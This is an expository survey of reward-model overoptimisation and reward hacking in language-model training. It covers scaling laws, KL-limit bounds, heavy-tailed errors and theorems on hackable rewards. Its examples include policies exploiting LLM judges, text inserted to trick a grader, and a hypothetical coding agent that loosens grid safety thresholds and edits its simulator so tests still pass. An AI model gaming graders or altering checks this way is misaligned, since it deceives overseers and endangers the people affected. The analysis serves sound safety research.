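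In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the largest policy deteriorated first when the judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320. The two smallest were still near their best when measurements ended at around step 460. When the judges gave only a verdict, larger policies reached higher gold ratings and did not show this early decline.

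These results may not contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared KL distances rather than steps. A large policy could peak at an earlier step because it reaches the same KL distance in fewer steps. The surviving KL records from the 2026 experiments are too incomplete to show whether this is the explanation.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K nats on the KL distance, they argue, the achievable gain grows in proportion to

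√min(log M, K)

The smaller of log M and K sets the limit, so extra optimisation doesn't help when data are scarce, nor do extra data when the KL limit is tight.

Their argument uses a simplified model. Each possible answer has its own gold reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The initial policy chooses answers without information about the rewards, so its average reward is μ. The trained policy chooses after seeing the comparisons, and its gain is its average reward minus μ.

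The first step is to show that the gain cannot exceed σ√(2K). Let Q be the joint distribution of rewards, data and chosen answer under the initial policy, and let P be the same under the trained policy. The two differ only in how the policy chooses, so the KL divergence of P from Q is at most K. For any quantity f,

average of f under P ≤ KL(P, Q) + log(average of e^f under Q)

This follows from rewriting the average of e^f under Q as an average of e^(f − log(P/Q)) under P. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, and the average of f − log(P/Q) under P is the average of f minus the KL divergence.

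Now let f be t(R − μ), where R is the reward of the chosen answer and t is any positive number. The left side becomes t times the gain. Under Q the reward follows the bell curve, for which the average of e^(t(R − μ)) is e^(t²σ²/2). Therefore

t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, or gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, including the value that makes the right side smallest, t = √(2K)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), and their sum is σ√(2K). At 8 nats, for example, no policy can gain more than four standard deviations. Mroueh derived the same ceiling for a fixed reward.

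The amount of comparison data sets a second ceiling. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and choosing any other answer gains nothing on average because the data contain no information about it. At best, the policy picks the top answer among those that labellers compared and that suit the prompt. If a fraction p of all answers suit a given prompt, this gives an expected gain of at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come within a factor of √2 of the combined ceiling when K and M are large. Their construction compares every pair among about √(2M) answers, which reveals the complete ranking of those answers.

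Adding data raises the ceiling slowly because of the logarithm. Even in the most favourable case, p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

The advice for a developer setting a KL budget is to let K grow in proportion to log(pM). The budget can rise by about 2.3 nats with ten times as many comparisons, and by about 0.7 with twice as many. A developer would still have to find the peak once by measurement to set the starting budget, because p is hard to measure and PPO achieves less per nat than best-of-n. They could then use the rule to decide how much to raise the budget when more data arrive.

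The theory also doesn't produce a downturn. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of the gold reward from the available comparisons, so the two agree on average. Loosening the KL limit therefore can never lower the expected gold reward, which levels off and stays flat. A decline like the one Gao and colleagues measured requires a proxy that uses its data less well than this ideal one.

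To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as gold and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them to make up to 300,000 comparisons. For each trained proxy, they ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward across values of n. They fitted a straight line to these peaks as a function of √log M. They repeated the test with a method that reweights the sampled answers towards high scores, an idealised version of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

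The table gives R², the share of the variation in peak gold reward that each fit explains, for some of the best-of-n runs.

| Proxy size | Labels | R² with √log M | R² with log M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Clean | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 |

Across all settings, R² for √log M ran from 0.947 to 0.992. Fits based on M or √M were far worse, so the evidence for very slow growth is strong, though the evidence for the square root is weaker. Plain log M did about as well with the smallest proxy and slightly better with noisy labels. The two are hard to tell apart because log M only ranges from 6.4 to 12.6 in this experiment, and over that range its square root is almost a straight line. They would differ more at larger scales. A further hundredfold increase in data, to 30 million comparisons, would bring a gain equal to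 59% of the improvement seen across the whole experiment if √log M is right, and 74% if log M is.

The experiment has other limits. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The benefit of a larger M may come partly from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. They also fitted the height of the peak but not its position, and the advice about KL budgets depends on the position. They used no human labels and trained no policy, and they name both as future work.

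### Human ratings and newer models

Human ratings do support the formula for the first part of the curve. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, prove that gently shifting probability towards high-scoring items changes the human rating by approximately

A√K + B·K

Since √K is d, this is the best-of-n formula with A in place of α and B in place of −β. The coefficient A is √2 times σ, the standard deviation of the human ratings, times their correlation with the proxy. At first, the gain is therefore the maximum possible gain, σ√(2K), multiplied by the correlation, so a proxy that correlates at 0.5 with human ratings achieves half the maximum.

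Choi and colleagues tested this on summaries, machine translations and stories that several people had rated. They estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the gains on the other 70%. The forecast was more accurate with both terms than with A alone. But they checked it only up to 0.10 nats, which is less than the 0.19 nats of best-of-2. They treat a negative B as a sign that gains are slowing and make no prediction about a later fall.

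The summarisation project's human evidence for the fall after the peak remains important because most later experiments use a model as the judge, and synthetic labels may differ from human ones in ways that matter. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which simulates human labellers, compared reward models trained with between 0% and 35% of the labels flipped and concluded that such noise may be important for understanding how models learn from real human preferences.

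The decline does appear in actual training of newer models. In one run from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, a policy with 4 billion parameters was trained against a reasoning judge of the same size. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's Elo rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 according to that judge but fell from 803 to 501 according to the gold model. The two ratings are on separate scales, so only their directions are comparable.

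In the clearest failure to reproduce the full curve, the initial rise was missing. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used GRPO to train policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems. The reward came from a language model that judged whether each proposed solution was right without seeing the correct answer. Because the problems have known answers, Wang could measure true accuracy without a gold model.

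The judges accepted more and more solutions, but accuracy on new problems rose by no more than four percentage points in any of the 12 pairings of policy and judge, and in several it collapsed. With a 0.5-billion-parameter policy and a 3-billion-parameter judge, the acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 1-billion-parameter judge from another model family, the acceptance rate reached 100% and the same policy's accuracy fell to 2%. One accepted solution correctly found that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

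Wang also trained both policies with the correct answers as the reward. The larger one gained about five points, so the judges caused its failure to improve when they supplied the reward. The smaller one showed no detectable gain even with a perfect reward, so its flat accuracy under the judges may only mean that the training was too short or the model too weak.

Larger judges were more robust here, as larger reward models were for Gao and colleagues. Late in training, a judge with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 99% of the smaller policy's wrong answers. Judges from the same model family with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters accepted 86% and 47%, respectively.

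*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. For instance, a proxy that is always wrong by the same amount still ranks answers perfectly, so even heavy optimisation does no harm. The pattern depends on which answers the proxy overrates and how soon optimisation reaches them. Wang's judges accepted between 16% and 56% of wrong answers before training, so the policies had mistakes to exploit from the first step, which makes the missing initial rise less surprising.

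## How selecting on an error-prone score loses value

Gao and colleagues' formulas describe how the gold reward rises and falls but don't explain why. An answer can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and picking the highest-scoring answers favours both. How much of the gain is real and whether quality eventually falls depend on how large the errors can get and which answers they affect.

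### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation weakens the link between a proxy and a goal.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus noise. If two answers to a history question are equally good but the reward model overrates one of them, selection picks that one, and its score overstates its quality.

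In the extremal kind, a relationship that holds for ordinary cases no longer holds at extreme values. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that may learn to reward length itself if longer answers are always better in the comparison data. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the data, at lengths where extra text no longer helps. In other InstructGPT-style experiments, the team had seen optimised policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

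The causal kind arises when the proxy and the goal are correlated only because a third factor causes both. Suppose informative answers tend to be longer and better. Picking the longest of several ordinary answers will tend to find an informative one, but training a policy to write longer answers may only teach it to pad them.

The adversarial kind requires an agent that exploits the measure to pursue its own goal, such as a policy that inserts text designed to make a grading model award full marks.

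*Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Noise in the score can be estimated from ordinary answers, but a sharp change outside the range of those answers is harder to anticipate.

### Ordinary noise

The regressional case is simple enough to solve. Let X be the true reward of an answer and Z the reward model's error, both measured from their averages, so that the score is S = X + Z. Assume that X and Z are independent and follow bell-shaped (normal) distributions. Define

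k = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. Now subtract k times the score from the true reward. The covariance of the remainder, X − kS, with the score is

Var(X) − k(Var(X) + Var(Z)) = 0

For normal variables like these, zero covariance means independence. Knowing the score therefore gives no information about the remainder, whose average stays at zero, and

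average of X among answers with score s = k × s

If the errors vary as much as the true quality does, k is ½, so answers that score two points above the mean are on average only one point better than the mean. The next table applies this to best-of-n when X and Z each have a standard deviation of 1.

| n | Gain in proxy score | Gain in true reward | Gain if selection used the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
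| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Half the apparent gain is real at every n. More noise reduces this share, k. If the errors have nine times the variance of the true reward, k is 0.1. But k can't be negative, so a higher score always means a better answer on average, and harder selection never lowers the true reward.

A developer who knows k can correct the forecast by multiplying every score by it, but the same answer still wins because the ranking doesn't change. The online post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions whether the regressional kind belongs under Goodhart's law, since it doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. In the normal case, the relationship between score and quality indeed never breaks down. Gao and colleagues conclude that, because their gold reward fell, either the noise violates the assumptions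 or another mechanism is at work.

### Noise with heavy tails

The noise may not have the assumed shape. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is large, it is usually because one of them is enormous, whereas two normal quantities would more likely both be fairly large.

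Suppose half of all answers are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0. The reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise. The table gives the probability that an answer with a given score is good, for standard versions of three noise distributions. The Laplace distribution has exponential tails, and Student's t with three degrees of freedom has heavy tails.

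| Score | Normal noise | Laplace noise | Student's t noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 73% | 51% |

A bad answer needs one more point of error than a good one to reach the same score. Under normal noise, that extra point becomes less and less likely as the score rises, so very high scores come almost entirely from good answers. Under Laplace noise, the extra point always makes the error less likely by the same factor, 2.7. Under heavy-tailed noise, an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of quality. In the heavy-tailed column, the probability that the answer is good rises and then falls back towards 50%, so independent noise alone can produce overoptimisation.

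In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general result for best-of-n when the true reward is bounded. As n grows, the average true reward approaches its maximum if the noise in the score is normal, levels off below the maximum if the noise is Laplace, and returns to the initial average if the noise is heavy-tailed.

The decline in true value can be very slow. In simulations with up to 512 samples, Gui and colleagues found clear declines for Student's t noise with six or fewer degrees of freedom but none with 30, although in theory the decline must eventually occur. A stronger correlation between the proxy and the true value delayed and softened the decline but did not prevent it.

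### Heavy tails and the KL limit

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL limit can fail completely as a safeguard against reward-model errors. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the initial policy, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the initial one.

Their construction makes a few extremely high-scoring answers slightly less rare. Suppose that, for any t above 1, the initial policy's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³. It then scores above 1,000 once in a billion answers, and those answers average 1,500. Now train it to give such answers 0.5% of the time and leave the relative probabilities of all the others alone. The average proxy reward rises by about 7.5, and the KL distance is

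0.005 × log(0.005 / 10⁻⁹) + 0.995 × log(0.995) = 0.077 − 0.005 = 0.072 nats

The policy can get the same gain of 7.5 at an even smaller distance, 0.00014 nats, by giving answers that score above a million five times in every million. With a bell-shaped reward, the σ√(2K) ceiling limits the gain at 0.072 nats to 0.38 standard deviations.

If the true reward is light-tailed, here meaning that its tail shrinks at least exponentially, its average can't move far when the KL distance is tiny. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for cases where the proxy reward grows without limit but the true reward is no better than the initial policy's. This part of the argument doesn't require the error to be independent of the true reward.

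They also prove that weakening the KL penalty towards zero makes the average true reward grow without limit if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit.

The negative result shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training with an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to increase both the KL distance and the proxy reward, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more worried about training that holds the KL distance to a fixed limit. A policy can use that distance to improve its ordinary answers or to produce rare answers with extreme scores, and once those scores are high enough, the rare answers raise the proxy reward more. This last step is an informal argument rather than a theorem.

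Best-of-n can't exploit rare answers as much because it raises the probability of any answer at most n-fold. Even best-of-60,000 would return a one-in-a-billion answer at most 0.006% of the time. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the expected reward under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n. The true reward can still fall back to its initial average, as it does in Gui and colleagues' theorem.

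### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are not much like a language model's answers.

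Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the team also ran a search algorithm that changes tokens to raise Starling's score. The best sequence it found scored about 2.6 points above the Llama model's average. That sequence was so improbable under the Llama model that using it for 1% of answers would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only 0.026. In the heavy-tailed case, by contrast, a large gain in reward requires almost no divergence.

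The evidence points towards light tails, but it is indirect. The tests measured the distribution of scores, while the theorem that guarantees improvement concerns the distribution of errors. Light-tailed scores usually, but not necessarily, mean light-tailed errors. The search also covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

Gui and colleagues tested whether the highest-scoring answers were worse, using public data on tasks with checkable answers. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, failures at the top of the ranking were rare and occurred only in code generation. But the data had only 32 answers per prompt, which limits best-of-n to 2.5 nats, well short of the 10 nats that Gao and colleagues reached.

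In best-of-64 sampling, nearly half of the winning answers come from the top 1% of the score distribution. A scoring fault too rare to show up in an accuracy test can therefore determine which answer is returned.

### Errors that depend on the answer

Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality can't cause a decline, so if reward models have light-tailed errors, something else must explain the decline that Gao and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues think the errors weren't independent of quality, because optimising for high error may select features of answers that are bad in themselves. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search might reveal heavy tails in the open models.

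Dependence alone is not enough. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the goal and the error be correlated but keep them jointly normal. The share of the proxy gain that is real then becomes

(Var(X) + Cov(X, Z)) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2Cov(X, Z))

The slope of expected true reward against the score is negative if the errors are large enough and have a strong enough negative correlation with quality. With a true variance of 1, an error variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5, the slope is −0.25. But its sign is the same at every score, so the true reward either rises throughout or falls from the start. It can rise and then fall only if the relationship between score and quality changes as the score increases.

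That can happen with quite ordinary noise if the reward model's scores for bad answers vary more than its scores for good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works this out for tasks where every answer is right or wrong. Let the scores of correct answers be normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers normal with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. If μ_c is higher than μ_w but σ_w is larger than σ_c, accuracy first rises with n and then falls. The highest score among wrong answers catches up with the highest among correct ones at roughly

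n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²)

If correct answers score one point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1, wrong answers with a standard deviation of 1.5 catch up at about n = 7. With a standard deviation of 1.25 they catch up at about n = 3,000, and with 1.1 at about n = 5 × 10²¹, which is far too many to sample. A modest difference in spread can therefore determine whether a developer sees any decline.

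Gui and colleagues show that if the errors are normally distributed but largest for the worst answers, the true reward can end up below that of a randomly chosen answer. In one of their simulated failures, the proxy still ranked about 83% of pairs correctly. In the limit, this kind of noise can do more harm than independent heavy-tailed noise, which only returns the true reward to its starting average.

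Kwa and colleagues also show that an unbiased reward model isn't safe. In their counterexample, true quality has a standard deviation of 1. Answers within one point of average get a normal error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2, and the rest get no error. An answer that scores above 5 is then over 10,000 times more likely to be an ordinary answer with a lucky error than a truly excellent one. (They state that the average quality of the winners tends to 0 as the score rises. It actually tends to 1, because an answer near the top of the ordinary range needs less luck. Either way, it stops growing.)

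The error can also change when an input is unlike the reward model's training data. Gui and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write 256 answers to each of 500 competition maths problems, then scored the same answers in different formats. When one reward model, Tulu, received the question and answer in the usual format, accuracy peaked at n = 64 and showed no clear decline. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell by six percentage points by n = 256. Replacing the question with a placeholder prevented most of this fall, so the unfamiliar format seems to have caused more of it than the missing question did.

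### A rare answer that takes over

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a simple example in which a policy has three possible answers to a prompt. Each answer has a true probability of being acceptable and a spurious feature that the reward model also rewards. The reward is 0.6 times the probability plus 0.4 times the spurious feature.

| Answer | Initial probability | Acceptability | Spurious feature | Reward |
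|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Middling | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Flawed | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before optimisation, the expected acceptability is 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.743. The reward looks like a good proxy because its correlation with acceptability under the initial policy is 0.88. It ranks the two common answers correctly, and the answer it overrates makes up only 2% of samples on average.

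Now optimise under a KL penalty of strength λ = 0.01 (λ plays the part of β in the earlier penalty formula). The flawed answer's reward is 0.02 higher than the good answer's, so under the ideal policy its probability relative to the good answer grows by a factor of e^(0.02/0.01) = 7.4. The odds between them go from 2 : 49 to 14.8 : 49, which gives the flawed answer a 23% chance. The middling answer, 0.14 behind the good one, practically disappears. The expected acceptability is

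0.77 × 0.9 + 0.23 × 0.4 = 0.78

This is still better than at the start, but other values of λ show that the policy is already past its best.

| λ | KL distance (nats) | Probability of the flawed answer | Average reward | Expected acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.82 |
| 0.035 | 0.60 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
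| 0.005 | 2.30 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.55 |
| Towards 0 | 3.91 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

At first, optimisation mostly replaces middling answers with good ones. Once the middling answers are gone, it can raise the reward only by replacing good answers with flawed ones. Between λ = 0.035 and the limit, the average reward rises by 0.021, while acceptability falls by more than half.

Best-of-n follows the same pattern. It returns the flawed answer whenever that answer appears among the n samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. Expected acceptability peaks at 0.84 when n = 4 and falls to 0.47 by n = 100.

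In this example, one bad answer that scores slightly higher than the best one is enough to cause the damage, even without random noise or unbounded rewards. The bad answer's low initial probability delays the damage but doesn't prevent it.

### What α and β might stand for

Gao and colleagues tentatively match the two constants in their formulas to the regressional and extremal kinds of loss. Proxy scores grow roughly in proportion to d. If ordinary noise were the only problem, the gold reward would also grow in proportion to d, but more slowly, so they read the gap between the proxy's slope and α as the regressional loss. For instance, if the proxy gained two points per unit of d and α were 1, noise would account for half the apparent gain.

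The β term bends the gold reward away from a straight line. Gao and colleagues attribute most of this to extremal failures, which occur when optimisation produces answers outside the reward model's training range. If so, the fall in β with larger reward models means those models are more robust to unfamiliar answers. Gao and colleagues expect causal effects to look like regressional ones in their data, and adversarial effects to be absent.

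This reading is plausible, but the curves aren't enough to confirm it. Heavy-tailed noise, wider errors on bad answers and a rare overrated answer can all bend the gold reward curve downwards, so we can't tell the cause from a positive β. When a reader objected online that the effects might not separate so neatly, Gao and colleagues replied that simple independent noise can be separated out, but that the rest is "a bit blurry".

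The reinforcement-learning formula, R = d(α − β log d), raises a further difficulty. Its α is the value of R/d at d = 1, and that point depends on the unit of distance. Measuring KL in bits instead of nats raises the ratio α/β by 0.18 without any change in the policy or the rewards, because some of the β term moves into α. A constant that absorbs part of the other when the unit changes can't measure the regressional loss by itself. (The best-of-n formula doesn't have this problem, since a change of unit only rescales each constant.)

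The effect of reward-model size also fits this reading poorly. In the reinforcement-learning runs, α hardly changed as the reward model grew, but a larger reward model that predicts the gold scores better should have less noise, which should raise α.

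## Why a narrow objective has high-scoring bad answers

A narrow objective measures one quality of an answer and ignores the others that matter, so bad answers can score near the top even if the score is free of errors. For example, a perfect measure of readability would give higher scores to answers that leave out everything difficult, including the parts the reader needed.

### Qualities that compete for limited room

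Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show that optimising a reward drives down the qualities it ignores when they compete with the rewarded ones for limited resources. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a resource limit keeps them from all increasing indefinitely. The reward counts some of the attributes and ignores at least one.

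Their first theorem is that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the reward ignores is at its lowest possible value in that state. If one were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute. That would raise the reward, so the state could not have been final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation system that has four attributes, but two are enough to show the effect. Suppose an answer has simplicity x and accuracy y, both non-negative, and its true value is x + y. Space is limited, so x² + y² can be at most 100. The reward counts only simplicity.

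| Simplicity (the reward) | Accuracy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 9.9 | 1.4 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

At first, giving up a little accuracy makes the answer much simpler, and the answer improves overall. But gaining the last 0.1 points of simplicity lowers accuracy by 1.4 points. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a reward works near the starting point if it counts the attributes that add the most value there per unit of resource, provided the optimiser wastes no resources. Their model produces the same rise and fall as the reward-model experiments, and Gao and colleagues note that the two sets of curves look very similar.

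The loss in this example is limited because accuracy can't go below zero. A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Pushing any attribute far enough must make the world either impossible or bad, and at least one ignored attribute must be able to fall very low. Suppose simplicity (x) and accuracy (y) can both be negative, and the constraint is eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2. At x = 0, the best possible y is 0, so the true value, x + y, is 0. With the best possible y, the true value falls to −1.1 at x = 0.6 and −4.4 at x = 0.69. Simplicity can never reach 0.7, but the true value falls without limit as the optimiser pushes simplicity towards its upper limit.

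The result depends on diminishing returns or something similar. If the constraint were x + y ≤ 10, accuracy and simplicity would trade off one for one, and the total would stay at 10 however far the optimiser went.

A chatbot meets these assumptions only in part. Its answers compete for the reader's attention, and some qualities conflict directly. For example, a caveat can make an answer more accurate but harder to read. But training can often make an ordinary answer both simpler and more accurate, and the trade-off matters only once these easy improvements are gone. The theorems also assume that the optimiser gets as close as possible to the maximum reward, which a training run of limited length may not do.

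A reward can also fail by including something extra. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent receives a large reward, M, for reaching the real goal, but must then go through a long stretch without reward. The proxy adds a small reward, M/20 per step, for being at an intermediate stage that is useful only as a route to the goal. If each trip to the goal and back takes 100 steps, pursuing the goal yields only about M/100 per step, so the policy that scores best on the proxy stays at the intermediate stage and never reaches the goal. Checking a calculation is likewise a means to a correct answer, and a reward for checks could favour checking that never ends.

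### When two rewards never conflict

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) prove in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that developers can almost never find a simplified reward that is always safe to increase. In their terms, two rewards are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising one can never lower the other.

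Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (true value 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (true value 2). A proxy can also be unhackable when it ignores differences in importance. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives one point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (true value 2.5) above the kitchen alone (true value 3).

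The safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. For example, with the proxy that ignores only the kitchen, a robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing averages 0.5 on both the proxy's scoring and the owner's. A robot that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but 1 with the owner. The first robot therefore scores higher on the proxy, even though the owner prefers the second.

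Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all random policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so policies with equal average reward lie on a flat surface. Unless the surfaces for the two rewards are parallel, some small change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other.

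The problem remains even if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic. With a finite list of policies, however, there are always useful pairs of proxy and true rewards that can't be hacked.

This theorem applies to a chatbot. It assumes a finite number of situations and actions. If the situation is the text so far, a finite vocabulary and a maximum answer length make both finite. A language model is also a random policy, as the theorem requires. A reward for honesty alone is therefore hackable with respect to overall quality, unless it ranks all policies the same way overall quality does.

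But the theorem gives little indication of how much harm to expect. The conflicting policies may differ by a trivial amount, or training may never produce them. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict and write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition even covers policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which training is unlikely to find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover a solution to climate change. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition but compares only two policies, a reference policy and the one that maximises a repaired proxy. Limiting the comparison to these two makes it possible to prove that the proxy is unhackable.

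### How much a safe reward has to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures the problem in bits of information. It studies rewards that score outcomes rather than the actions that led to them. Such rewards are attractive because a developer can reward a cure for a disease without knowing how to find one, but they also leave the agent free to use any method.

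In one of their examples, a utility company rewards a highly capable coding agent for reducing outages on an energy grid and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then changes the simulator so that the code still passes, which an agent acting at random would be too incompetent to do. The reward improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

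The theorem gives a lower limit on the information about the designer's preferences that a safe reward must contain:

information ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips. The first comes up heads with a probability equal to the performance that counts as safe, and the second with a probability roughly equal to the performance that results from maximising a reward unrelated to the designer's wishes.

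The division by p arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. The agent probably can't reach any single good outcome the designer specifies, so the reward must also rank the alternatives correctly. If each outcome has a one in a thousand chance of being possible, the agent will have to go through about a thousand good outcomes to find one it can reach.

Suppose safe performance is 0.5 and performance under an unrelated reward is 0.01. Then D is 2.3 bits, and if p is one in a million, a safe reward needs at least 2.3 million bits. That is less than 300 kilobytes, but a comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so collecting them would take at least 2.3 million comparisons. Marklund and colleagues expect the true requirement to be far larger, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes and a safe reward might have to cover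 millions or billions of outcomes. The conclusion that a safe reward is impractical depends on those figures, which the theorem doesn't establish.

It also depends on the strong assumption that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Real preferences are more regular, since two answers that differ by a comma are about equally good, and reward models are useful only because of such regularities. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by grouping outcomes that have the same value. They get a bound of the same form, with p now referring to whole groups, and argue that p could still be tiny.

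The theorem applies only loosely to chatbots, because it concerns an agent that knows its environment and finds the best possible policy for a fixed reward. Developers usually train a chatbot for a limited time and then freeze it, so it doesn't explicitly maximise any reward when people use it. Marklund and colleagues leave open the question of when such frozen systems are safe. They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can supply, some reward gives better results than an uninformed policy if the agent optimises it weakly enough.

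### Training as a search for errors

A reward model learned from data also makes its own errors. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different 100-token answers, but a dataset of 300,000 comparisons contains at most 600,000 answers, so the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that a learned reward over such a large space may have absurdly high values in some direction.

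The reward model also compresses many qualities into one number. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a valid proof and a fabricated one may therefore receive the same score. If the fabricated proof is easier to produce, training can settle on it without losing reward. They propose this compression as a general explanation of reward hacking, but present it as a hypothesis.

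Reward model errors would matter less if the policy came across them only by chance, but training tends to collect the ones that inflate scores. Suppose a policy writes eight equally good answers to a prompt. The reward model gives seven of them 0.5 and mistakenly gives the eighth 2. Under GRPO, which compares each answer with its group, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38. The update makes the overrated answer and others like it more likely, so the same mistake has more influence on the next round. An underrated answer becomes rarer, and the policy soon stops producing it.

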